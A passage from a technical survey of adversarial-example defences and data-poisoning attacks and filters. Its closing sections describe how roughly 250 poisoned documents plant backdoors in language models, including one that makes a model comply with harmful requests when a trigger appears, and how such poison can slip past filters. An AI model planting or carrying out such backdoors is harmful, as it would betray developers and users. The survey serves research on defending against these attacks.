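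White-box attacks on a penalized network produced adversarial examples that fooled it and all the other networks equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against white-box attacks and against examples transferred from ordinary or adversarially trained networks. But no network, including the combined one, withstood examples transferred from a penalized network. This is a practical weakness because an attacker can train a substitute model with the penalty too.

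Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that adversarial examples made on penalized networks often looked like the class the attacker wanted. They asked 11 people to label altered digits without telling them the originals. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the examples made on penalized networks, 2.0% of those made on undefended networks and none of those made on distilled ones. On SVHN the figures, in the same order, were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. An attack that has to make a 3 look like an 8 is arguably less worrying than one that adds invisible noise. However, the study was small, and its tests of whether people found the penalized networks' mistakes more reasonable than ordinary ones gave *p*-values of 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

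The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch because it requires second derivatives. Adversarial training roughly tripled it in the same experiments.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, later tested the gradient penalty on a larger network, using CIFAR-10. They attacked the network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. It classified 95.34% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. Their ordinary network of the same kind had 95.29% accuracy on unaltered images, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy and may have been too weak to have much effect. A stronger penalty might have provided some robustness, but the result gives no reason to expect much.

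### Adversarial logit pairing

Another kind of penalty compares the model's outputs at two separate points, which avoids relying on the slope at one. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a version that uses an image *x* and an adversarial copy *x*′. Adversarial training teaches a network that both belong to the same class, but not that *x*′ is more like *x* than like any other image in that class. Their method adds this information by penalizing the distance between the two sets of logits:

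loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average of ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′)‖²

If an image has logits (5, 2, 1) and its adversarial copy has (3, 4, 1), the squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8. Training with the penalty brings the two sets of logits closer together.

Logit pairing gave its largest gain on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is much harder to defend than CIFAR-10. Kannan and colleagues trained on it for about six days with 53 graphics processors. Under white-box attack with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, adversarial training alone kept 3.9% accuracy, and logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. It also raised accuracy on easier data, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The ImageNet attacks took at most 10 steps, and each tried to make the model predict one particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues chose these targeted attacks because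 an untargeted one can succeed on ImageNet by making the model confuse two similar breeds of dog.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Using the evaluation code that came with it, they found that raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the model's accuracy. They then ran their own projected gradient descent attack for up to 1,000 steps.

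| ImageNet test at 16/255 | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Targeted, up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Targeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

The targeted attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-test therefore does not strictly refute the 27.9% figure, but nobody outside the team could check it.

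Plots of the loss around individual test images help explain the difference. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image, so a gradient-based attack needed more steps to raise it. Adversarial examples still existed, and at 16/255 the defended network did about as badly as an undefended one. This is a mild case of gradient masking, which an attacker can overcome by running the attack for longer.

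Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the method differs from standard adversarial training in two ways. It trains partly on unaltered images, and the targeted examples it generates during training are not the worst an attacker could find. The second difference seems more likely to explain the method's weakness, because TRADES, a more successful method, also trains on unaltered images.

In the same 2018 paper, Kannan and colleagues also paired random unaltered images, usually from different classes, and penalized the difference between their logits. They expected this to be only a baseline, but it appeared to make networks on MNIST and SVHN highly robust. So did "logit squeezing", which penalizes large logits and resembles ordinary regularization more than a defence. Neither method uses adversarial examples, and it is hard to see why making a cat's logits resemble a lorry's should protect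 either image. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) offers the likely explanation, which is that these methods can stop gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues started by splitting robust error, a model's error under attack, into the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error comes from inputs the model misclassifies even when they are unaltered, while boundary error comes from inputs it classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

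Accuracy on natural inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into strips of width ε, and the correct label alternates between strips. A classifier that learns every strip makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100%, because an attacker who can move an input by ε can always push it into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but attacks can't increase its error.

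Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

loss = −ln *p*ᵧ(*x*) + β · max over ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( *p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input, where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct class. The second term penalizes the largest difference between the model's probabilities on the original input and those on any nearby input. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.

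Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the first class correct, and gives the worst nearby image (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The first term is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.21, so the total loss is 0.57 with β = 1 and about 1.6 with β = 6. A network that gave all three classes equal probability for every input would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, for either β. On this image, the network that ignores its input would therefore have the lower loss with β = 6, which is the extreme end of the trade-off. In practice, training is meant to find a network that keeps both terms reasonably low.

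Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a limit of 0.031 and a 20-step attack:

| β | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes at low values of β. Raising β from 3 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under attack by only one. On MNIST, the same changes in β reduce ordinary accuracy very little, probably because the task is easier.

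TRADES adds a penalty to the loss, but it still needs adversarial examples throughout training because the maximum in the second term has no simple formula. For each image, the developer runs projected gradient descent, with 10 steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments, to find the input whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of the original. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy because at the original image the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero and the attack would never move. Unlike a gradient penalty, this search covers the whole permitted range around the image.

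Random noise is a poor substitute for the search. In the same comparison, a method that penalizes the difference between an image and a randomly perturbed copy kept only 0.15% accuracy under attack. An attacker looks for one bad direction among thousands of dimensions, and random noise is very unlikely to match it.

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy without an attack and 56.61% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for standard adversarial training. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's accuracy only to 56.43%, whereas a similar increase had made adversarial logit pairing ineffective. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which entrants defended image classifiers against one another's black-box attacks. Attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

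The second term does not use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes one such scheme, in which an ordinary model labels the extra images and the new network trains on both sets. But *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES training can be unstable and that tests can overestimate the resulting model's robustness.

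### Testing published claims with AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had published robustness figures for dozens of defences, but the figures were hard to compare because each team had chosen its own attack settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune anything. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

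Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the permitted limit. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss that replaces probabilities with a ratio of logits:

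DLR = −( *z*ᵧ − highest other logit ) / ( highest logit − third-highest logit )

For logits of (5, 2, 1), with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. A distilled network's larger logits, (500, 200, 100), give −300/400, also −0.75. Multiplying the logits by a constant therefore does not stop this attack from using the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of the loss that tries nine wrong classes in turn.

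The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. All but one scored lower than their designers had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. A CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and one by Pang and colleagues fell from 31.4% to zero. The choice of loss mattered greatly for Pang's model, which kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of the attack but fell to zero under the version with the new loss.

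Adversarial training and related methods held up best. The standard version fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. The highest CIFAR-10 score, 59.53%, came from a model by Carmon and colleagues that was also trained on additional data. Several defences that had been reported to beat standard adversarial training were in fact much worse. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It is also a static test, because it runs the same four attacks whatever the defence.

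RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It mainly accepts models that always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimization procedure to produce an answer, since defences that break these rules often amount to gradient masking. To discourage developers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack, RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks and records each model's lowest known accuracy under attack.

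Scores have risen considerably since 2020. *Initial Query*, by Carlini, reproduces a copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking from about early 2024. The leading entry, trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, had 93.27% accuracy without an attack and 71.07% under AutoAttack, with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. One of the teacher networks in Lee and Chung's 2025 distillation experiments has since beaten that AutoAttack score, reaching 73.71%. On unaltered images, the 2024 leader came within about two points of an ordinary network, so the loss of accuracy had become fairly small for developers with the extra data and computation. Even so, changing each colour value by at most about 3% of its range could make it misclassify nearly a quarter of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

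## Outlier detection: rejecting suspicious inputs and suspicious training data

An outlier detector scores each input by how unusual it looks and rejects those beyond some threshold. It might flag an altered image that the model cannot classify correctly, and many researchers thought detecting such images would be easier than classifying them. The same kind of score can filter suspicious examples out of the training data. In both cases, the defender has plenty of normal data to learn from but can only guess what an attack will look like, and the attacker can look for inputs that score as normal.

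### Three ways to score an input

Many detectors examine a network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. Write *h*(*x*) for the values in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its logits. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two scores. The first measures how densely training examples surround the input in this feature space:

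density(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₛ exp( −‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*s*)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over the *n* training examples *s* of the class the network predicted, and σ controls how close an example must be to add much to the density. With σ = 1, an input at distances 1, 1 and 2 from three training examples has a density of (0.37 + 0.37 + 0.02)/3 ≈ 0.25. An input at distances 3, 3 and 4 has a density of about 0.0001, so the detector would probably reject it.

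The second score uses dropout while the network is answering. The detector runs the same input through the network *L* times, switching off different random units each time, and measures how much the probabilities *p*ᵣ(*x*) vary:

*U*(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σᵣ ‖*p*ᵣ(*x*)‖² − ‖(1/*L*) Σᵣ *p*ᵣ(*x*)‖²

If every pass gives the same answer, *U* is zero. If one pass gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.3, 0.7), the average squared length is 0.70, the squared length of the average is 0.52, and *U* is 0.18. A legitimate image should keep its label whichever units dropout turns off, while an adversarial example should depend on details that dropout disturbs.

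Feinman and colleagues suggested combining the two scores and reported an AUC of 90% or more in some cases. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random legitimate input. It summarizes performance over all thresholds, so an operator cannot work out from a high value alone how many attacks the detector will catch at a tolerable false positive rate.

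The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the mean μ of a class, taking into account how the features normally vary:

*d*(*x*) = √( (*h*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ) )

Here *C* is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that is 1 above the mean on both features has a distance of 1.03, while an input that is 1 above on one and 1 below on the other has a distance of 4.47. The Euclidean distance from the mean is 1.41 for both inputs.

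*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this to neural networks. The method measures the distance to the closest class mean at each layer, and a small additional model weights the layers' scores to classify the input as normal or suspicious. The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), classifying images by their Mahalanobis distance worked about as well as the softmax or better, which supports the assumption. But that result concerns ordinary images, and an attacker can craft an input whose features lie close to the wrong class's mean.

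The score is still in use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) fits it to a language model's internal features to flag jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's safety training). The paper reports that the score works well on several types of jailbreak.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the density and dropout scores. They considered a static attack, by an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, and two adaptive attacks. In one adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. In the other, the attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has to build a substitute from separate data.

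Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against the static attack. Most of the designers had tested against older methods, while Carlini and Wagner used the L2 attack they had developed to break defensive distillation. One detector, a second neural network that examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method or the pixel-ranking attack. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples made with the L2 attack, and it also flagged 28% of legitimate images. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image.

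Another detector examined inputs along the directions in which training images vary least. Adversarial examples stood out on MNIST only because the attack had slightly changed the pixels around the edge of the image, which are nearly always zero in that dataset. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid the detector by not changing the image along these low-variance directions.

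To attack a classifier and a separate detector network together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function with an extra class for "adversarial", whose logit is

(*D*(*x*) + 1) × the classifier's highest logit

*D*(*x*) is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the input. If the highest ordinary logit is 10, the extra class has the highest logit when *D* is 0.3, because its logit is then 13, but not when *D* is −0.3, which lowers it to 7. The attacker can run the existing L2 attack on this function, and any example classified as the target class fools both networks. To evade the density score, the attacker instead adds a penalty that falls to zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images.

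The cost to an attacker with full knowledge is the increase in the average L2 distance:

| Detector | MNIST (2.05 without a detector) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class inside the classifier | 2.26 | less than 5% further |
| Separate network examining the image | 2.31 | less than 5% further |
| Separate network examining inner layers | claimed only for CIFAR-10 | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Feature density | 3.81 | static attack already succeeds |
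| Disagreement across dropout passes | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times further |

The dropout detector did best. It caught 75% of the static attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% of those from the first adaptive attack. As in Carlini and Wagner's earlier tests, the adaptive attack had limited success because the score *U* uses probabilities instead of logits. They then fixed several random choices of units to switch off, and used the resulting networks' logits to search for a change that fooled all the networks at once. This succeeded 98% of the time. The changes were becoming visible on MNIST but were still imperceptible on CIFAR-10, where a distance of 1.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 2% of its range.

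An example that works for every choice of dropped units is almost as hard to find as one that transfers to an unknown network. This explains why evading the dropout detector took larger changes to the image, and why keeping the detector secret added little protection. Examples made on a substitute network evaded it 90% of the time on MNIST, or 98% if the attacker accepted an average distance of 4.23 from the original image. For the density score, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken, and they found no property that reliably distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images.

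### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a link between the two tasks. Call a detector robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and if for every altered copy within ε it either gives the correct label or rejects the copy. Anyone who has such a detector can use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input *x̂*, the classifier works as follows:

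1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts it, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search the inputs within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must then find an input that the detector accepts, because *x* itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of *x̂*. The search may find a different input, *x*′, but by the triangle inequality *x*′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*. Within that distance, every input the detector accepts gets the correct label, so the label is correct in either case. For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect four errors in a message can correct two.

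Step 2 is usually impractical because searching every nearby input of a deep network is intractable. So the theorem does not rule out a good detector that nobody can turn into a fast classifier. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that the main obstacle to robust classification is a shortage of data rather than computation. If that is right, a claim of robust detection at distance ε should be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an inefficient detector robust at ε.

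To apply this to published detectors, Tramèr first converted their results into a single measure, robust accuracy. The model succeeds on an input unless it misclassifies the original, wrongly rejects it, or accepts an altered copy with the wrong label. Subtracting the rates of these three failures from 100% gives a cautious estimate of robust accuracy. For example, a detector with 5% ordinary error, 19% missed attacks and 20% false positives has a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares some of the claims with the best classifiers available at the time.

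| Detector and dataset | Claim for the detector | Implied classifier | Best actual classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, CIFAR-10 | 43% at L2 distance 2.7 | 43% at 1.35 | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019), CIFAR-10 | 75% at L2 distance 2.9 | 75% at 1.45 | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 81% at L-infinity distance 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021), MNIST | 74% at L2 distance 8.9 | 74% at 4.45 | 0% |

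For 12 of the 14 detectors examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The MNIST claim in the last row cannot be right, because a distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Classifiers have improved since 2021, but the Mahalanobis claim would still be remarkable, because it is higher than the accuracy of Lee and Chung's most robust teacher at the smaller limit of 8/255.

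Many of the original papers had tested only static attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as if they covered every attack within the limit. Some of the designers may not have meant to claim that much. The comparison is still useful as a warning to readers, because a detection rate of 90% against a few known attacks is easy to mistake for a robustness figure. The proof also does not cover patch attacks, which matter for road signs, because the size of a sticker or patch does not obey the triangle inequality.

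### How many alarms are false

Real attackers are often careless, so a detector could be worth having even if an expert can evade it. Its usefulness then depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% produces

0.90 × 100 = 90 correct alarms

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

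Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Spending one minute on each alarm would take staff about 168 hours a day, the full working day of 21 people. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one legitimate input in 11,000. At the inner-layer detector's 28% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, the service would get about 280,000 false alarms a day.

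The operator could reject flagged inputs automatically, which saves staff time but refuses 10,000 legitimate requests a day. Automatic rejection also lets the attacker try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the operator also looks for patterns across queries.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. This is much more informative than overall accuracy. For a busy service, however, a 1% rate may still be far too high. A detector makes more sense where attacks are common. If a million inputs included 10,000 attacks, a detector that caught 90% of attacks at this rate would give 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones.

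### Filtering the training data

False positives are less of a problem in training, because a defender can usually discard some legitimate examples without much harm. The attacker is also more restricted, because poisoned examples have to get past the filter and still change the model. Examples that closely resemble the clean data might be too ordinary to affect what it learns.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for problems with two classes. The sphere filter removes any example that is too far from the mean of its labelled class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class means, because this is the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. With μᵧ as the mean of the example's class and μ₋ᵧ as the mean of the other, an example must satisfy

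‖*x* − μᵧ‖ ≤ *r* (sphere) and |(*x* − μᵧ) · (μᵧ − μ₋ᵧ)| ≤ *s* (slab)

The defender chooses the thresholds *r* and *s* to discard a certain share of the data, then trains a linear classifier called a support vector machine on what remains. The attacker knows the clean data and the whole procedure, and adds poisoned examples. Their number is a fraction ε of the number of clean examples.

Testing a filter against a list of attacks leaves open the possibility of a better attack, so Steinhardt and colleagues derived a limit on the damage from any attack:

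worst test loss ≲ min over θ of [ average clean loss(θ) + ε · max over accepted (*x*, *y*) of loss(θ, *x*, *y*) ]

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so no other model θ has a lower total. For a fixed θ, the attacker does the most damage by putting every poisoned example at the accepted point where the loss is highest. The bracketed expression is therefore an upper limit on the damage for every θ, and the researchers look for the θ that makes it lowest.

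Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 at any point the filter accepts. With ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the error can be at most 9%. To find such a model, the algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted point with the highest loss and adjusts the model. These points also form a working attack, which shows how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve.

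The guarantee is approximate. It assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data and that the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs. The first version also assumes that the defender knows the true class means, but a defender whose dataset may be poisoned does not know them.

Under these assumptions, the filters protected two image datasets well, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of photographs of dogs and fish. Even with ε = 0.3, the upper limit on the error was 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, and no attack the researchers tried pushed the actual error above 4%. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data. The IMDB model counts 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. An attacker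 can use the irrelevant words to build examples that stay within the permitted distance but mislead the model.

In practice, a defender has to estimate the means from data that include the poison. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference, and the limits for the two image datasets remained low. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the estimated means, which rotated the slab and let in points that the original filter would have rejected. The error on the digits then rose to 40%.

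### Attacks that pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied how an attacker could get past five filters. Besides the sphere and slab filters, one removes examples far from their five nearest neighbours, one removes examples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, and one removes examples outside the main directions of variation. Each filter discarded 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past the filters, because the attacks' designers had not taken such defences into account.

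Filters that judge examples individually can miss groups of poisoned examples. If an attacker adds six nearly identical examples, each has five very close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them all as normal. Clustering also makes the model fit the poisoned examples more closely, which lowers their loss. It need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine, any model an attacker can produce with many different poisoned points can also be produced with copies of just two, one in each class, provided that the filter accepts a convex region. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

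The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool in this way because a few examples barely move a class mean. The attacker instead looks for harmful points that these filters accept. One version of the attack estimates how moving a poisoned point slightly would change the trained model, moves the point in the direction that most increases the test error, and then projects it back to the nearest position the filters accept. Projected gradient descent works similarly on inputs, but the poisoning attack is slow because each step has to account for retraining.

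| Dataset | Poison added | Error before | Error after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 3% | 3% | 24% | Koh and colleagues |
| IMDB reviews | 3% | 12% | 29% | Koh and colleagues |
| Dogs and fish | 3% | 1% | 8% | Koh and colleagues |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30% | 1% | 40% | Steinhardt and colleagues |

For Enron, 3% means about 124 emails added to 4,137. The attacker had considerable advantages, including knowing the test data and how strongly the defender regularized the model. A person might also have noticed the poisoned emails, because the attack chose word counts that need not match any sensible text. On the digits, the 2018 attack had no appreciable effect with 3% poison, in line with the earlier guarantee. A defender therefore cannot tell how well a filter works without testing it on data like their own.

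Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make poisoning worse, even though it limits the influence of any single example. A heavily regularized model may have to shift its whole decision boundary to fit a few odd examples, which a more flexible model can sometimes fit without changing its answers elsewhere.

These attacks targeted linear models. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had slightly altered 2,000 training images, or 4% of the total. These small changes to real images gave the filter very little to detect. When it discarded 500 images from the affected group, it removed 248 poisoned ones, compared with the 200 expected by chance. When it discarded 1,000, it removed 467 instead of 400, so more than three quarters of the poisoned images remained.

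### Poisoning large language models

Language models learn from text collected across the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

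The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The attack aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, far below the 3% in the spam experiments.

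The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attacker's examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues did not test any filters and list filtering as future work. A filter that checks whether text is fluent would probably catch most of their gibberish documents. It might do worse against another backdoor they tested, which makes a model switch from English to German, because both halves of each poisoned document can be normal text. A filter that discards a fixed share of documents as unusual could easily miss 250 among more than 100 million.

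The attacker also has the advantage if the filter is good but imperfect. If it removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who publishes 2,500 instead of 250 would still expect 250 to get through, and even before filtering, all 2,500 would make up only 0.0016% of the largest dataset. The developer can tolerate a high false positive rate, since losing 1% of the ordinary text would probably do little harm, but would have no practical way to find the attack among more than a million discarded documents.

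The experiments do not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. They also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who made a model learn a response to a secret prompt without including either the prompt or the response in the training data, so a filter that searches for suspicious triggers would find nothing.

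## One model with all three: the extended defensive distillation of 2017

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) combines distillation, regularization and outlier detection in a single network to repair defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had broken the year before. A first network estimates its own uncertainty about each training image, and a second network learns from labels that include this uncertainty. The second network has the same shape as the first, except for one extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. During training, a penalty on its logits is meant to make small changes to an image less effective as attacks.

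The softmax temperature stays at 1 throughout, which removes the direct cause of the inflated logits in the original method. The developer still does not have to generate adversarial examples, which Papernot and McDaniel hoped would make the defence less dependent on the attacks known at the time.

### Turning uncertainty into labels

The first network trains on the ordinary labels. The developer then runs each training image through it *N* times with dropout still switched on and records the logits. If *z*ⱼᵐ is the logit for class *j* in pass *m*, and *z̄*ⱼ is its average over all the passes, the uncertainty is the variance

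σ(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σₘ Σⱼ ( *z*ⱼᵐ(*x*) − *z̄*ⱼ(*x*) )²

Suppose two passes give logits of (5, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 1). The average is (4, 3, 1). Each pass has a squared distance of 2 from the average, so σ is 2. If the most uncertain image in the training set has a σ of 4, this image has a relative uncertainty of 0.5.

The new label divides a total of 1 between the correct class and the outlier class:

correct class: 1 − α · σ(*x*)/σₘₐₓ

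outlier class: α · σ(*x*)/σₘₐₓ

every other class: 0

Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9, so the example image gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. An image with a relative uncertainty above about 0.56 gets more than half of its label in the outlier class, so the second network learns to reject it even though it is legitimate. The most uncertain image gets 0.9 for the outlier class.

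Dividing by the highest σ in the training set makes every label depend on one extreme image. If that σ were 20 instead of 4, the example image would have a relative uncertainty of 0.1 and an outlier share of 0.09. A developer who moved to a messier dataset would probably have to choose α again.

The extended method keeps little of the original distillation. The 2015 soft labels recorded which classes resemble each other, but the new labels leave this out. The new label for a badly written 7 might be 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for the outlier class and 0 for 1. The first network passes only one number per image to the second.

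Training for the outlier class also includes no adversarial examples. It uses legitimate digits that the first network was uncertain about, and the defence relies on adversarial examples resembling those digits. Papernot and McDaniel expected the second network to become uncertain about any input far from its training data, but an adversarial example can be very close to a real image.

The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner tested was hard to evade because it made repeated passes over every incoming image. The extended defence uses repeated passes only to produce the training labels. The deployed network is a single model, which takes less computation to run but gives an attacker one fixed target.

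### A penalty with the wrong sign

Papernot and McDaniel expected the outlier class to help against larger perturbations. For smaller ones, they added this term to the second network's training loss:

−γ · max( highest wrong logit − correct logit , κ )

The wrong logits here exclude the outlier class. A grid search gave γ = 0.0005 and κ = 40. The aim is presumably to keep the correct class's logit so far above those of the other real classes that a small change to the image cannot reverse their order.

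As printed, the term does not do this if training minimizes the loss. For logits of (5, 2, 1), with the first class correct, the difference is 2 − 5 = −3. The maximum of −3 and 40 is 40, so the term equals −0.02. It stays at −0.02 and has no effect on training unless a wrong class leads by more than 40. If a wrong class led by 50, the term would fall to −0.025, which would lower the loss, so training would be pushed towards increasing that lead.

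The formula +γ · max(difference, −κ) would fit the purpose and has the same form as the function in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. For the same logits it equals −0.0015, and training can lower it to −0.02 by widening the correct class's lead from 3 to 40. The printed formula is probably a mistake, but the paper does not make clear which version produced the results.

The corrected version would risk misleading its testers with small gradients, as the original method did. With a lead of 40, a wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A 32-bit number can still store that, but very confident networks have small gradients. The small value of γ may have kept this effect slight.

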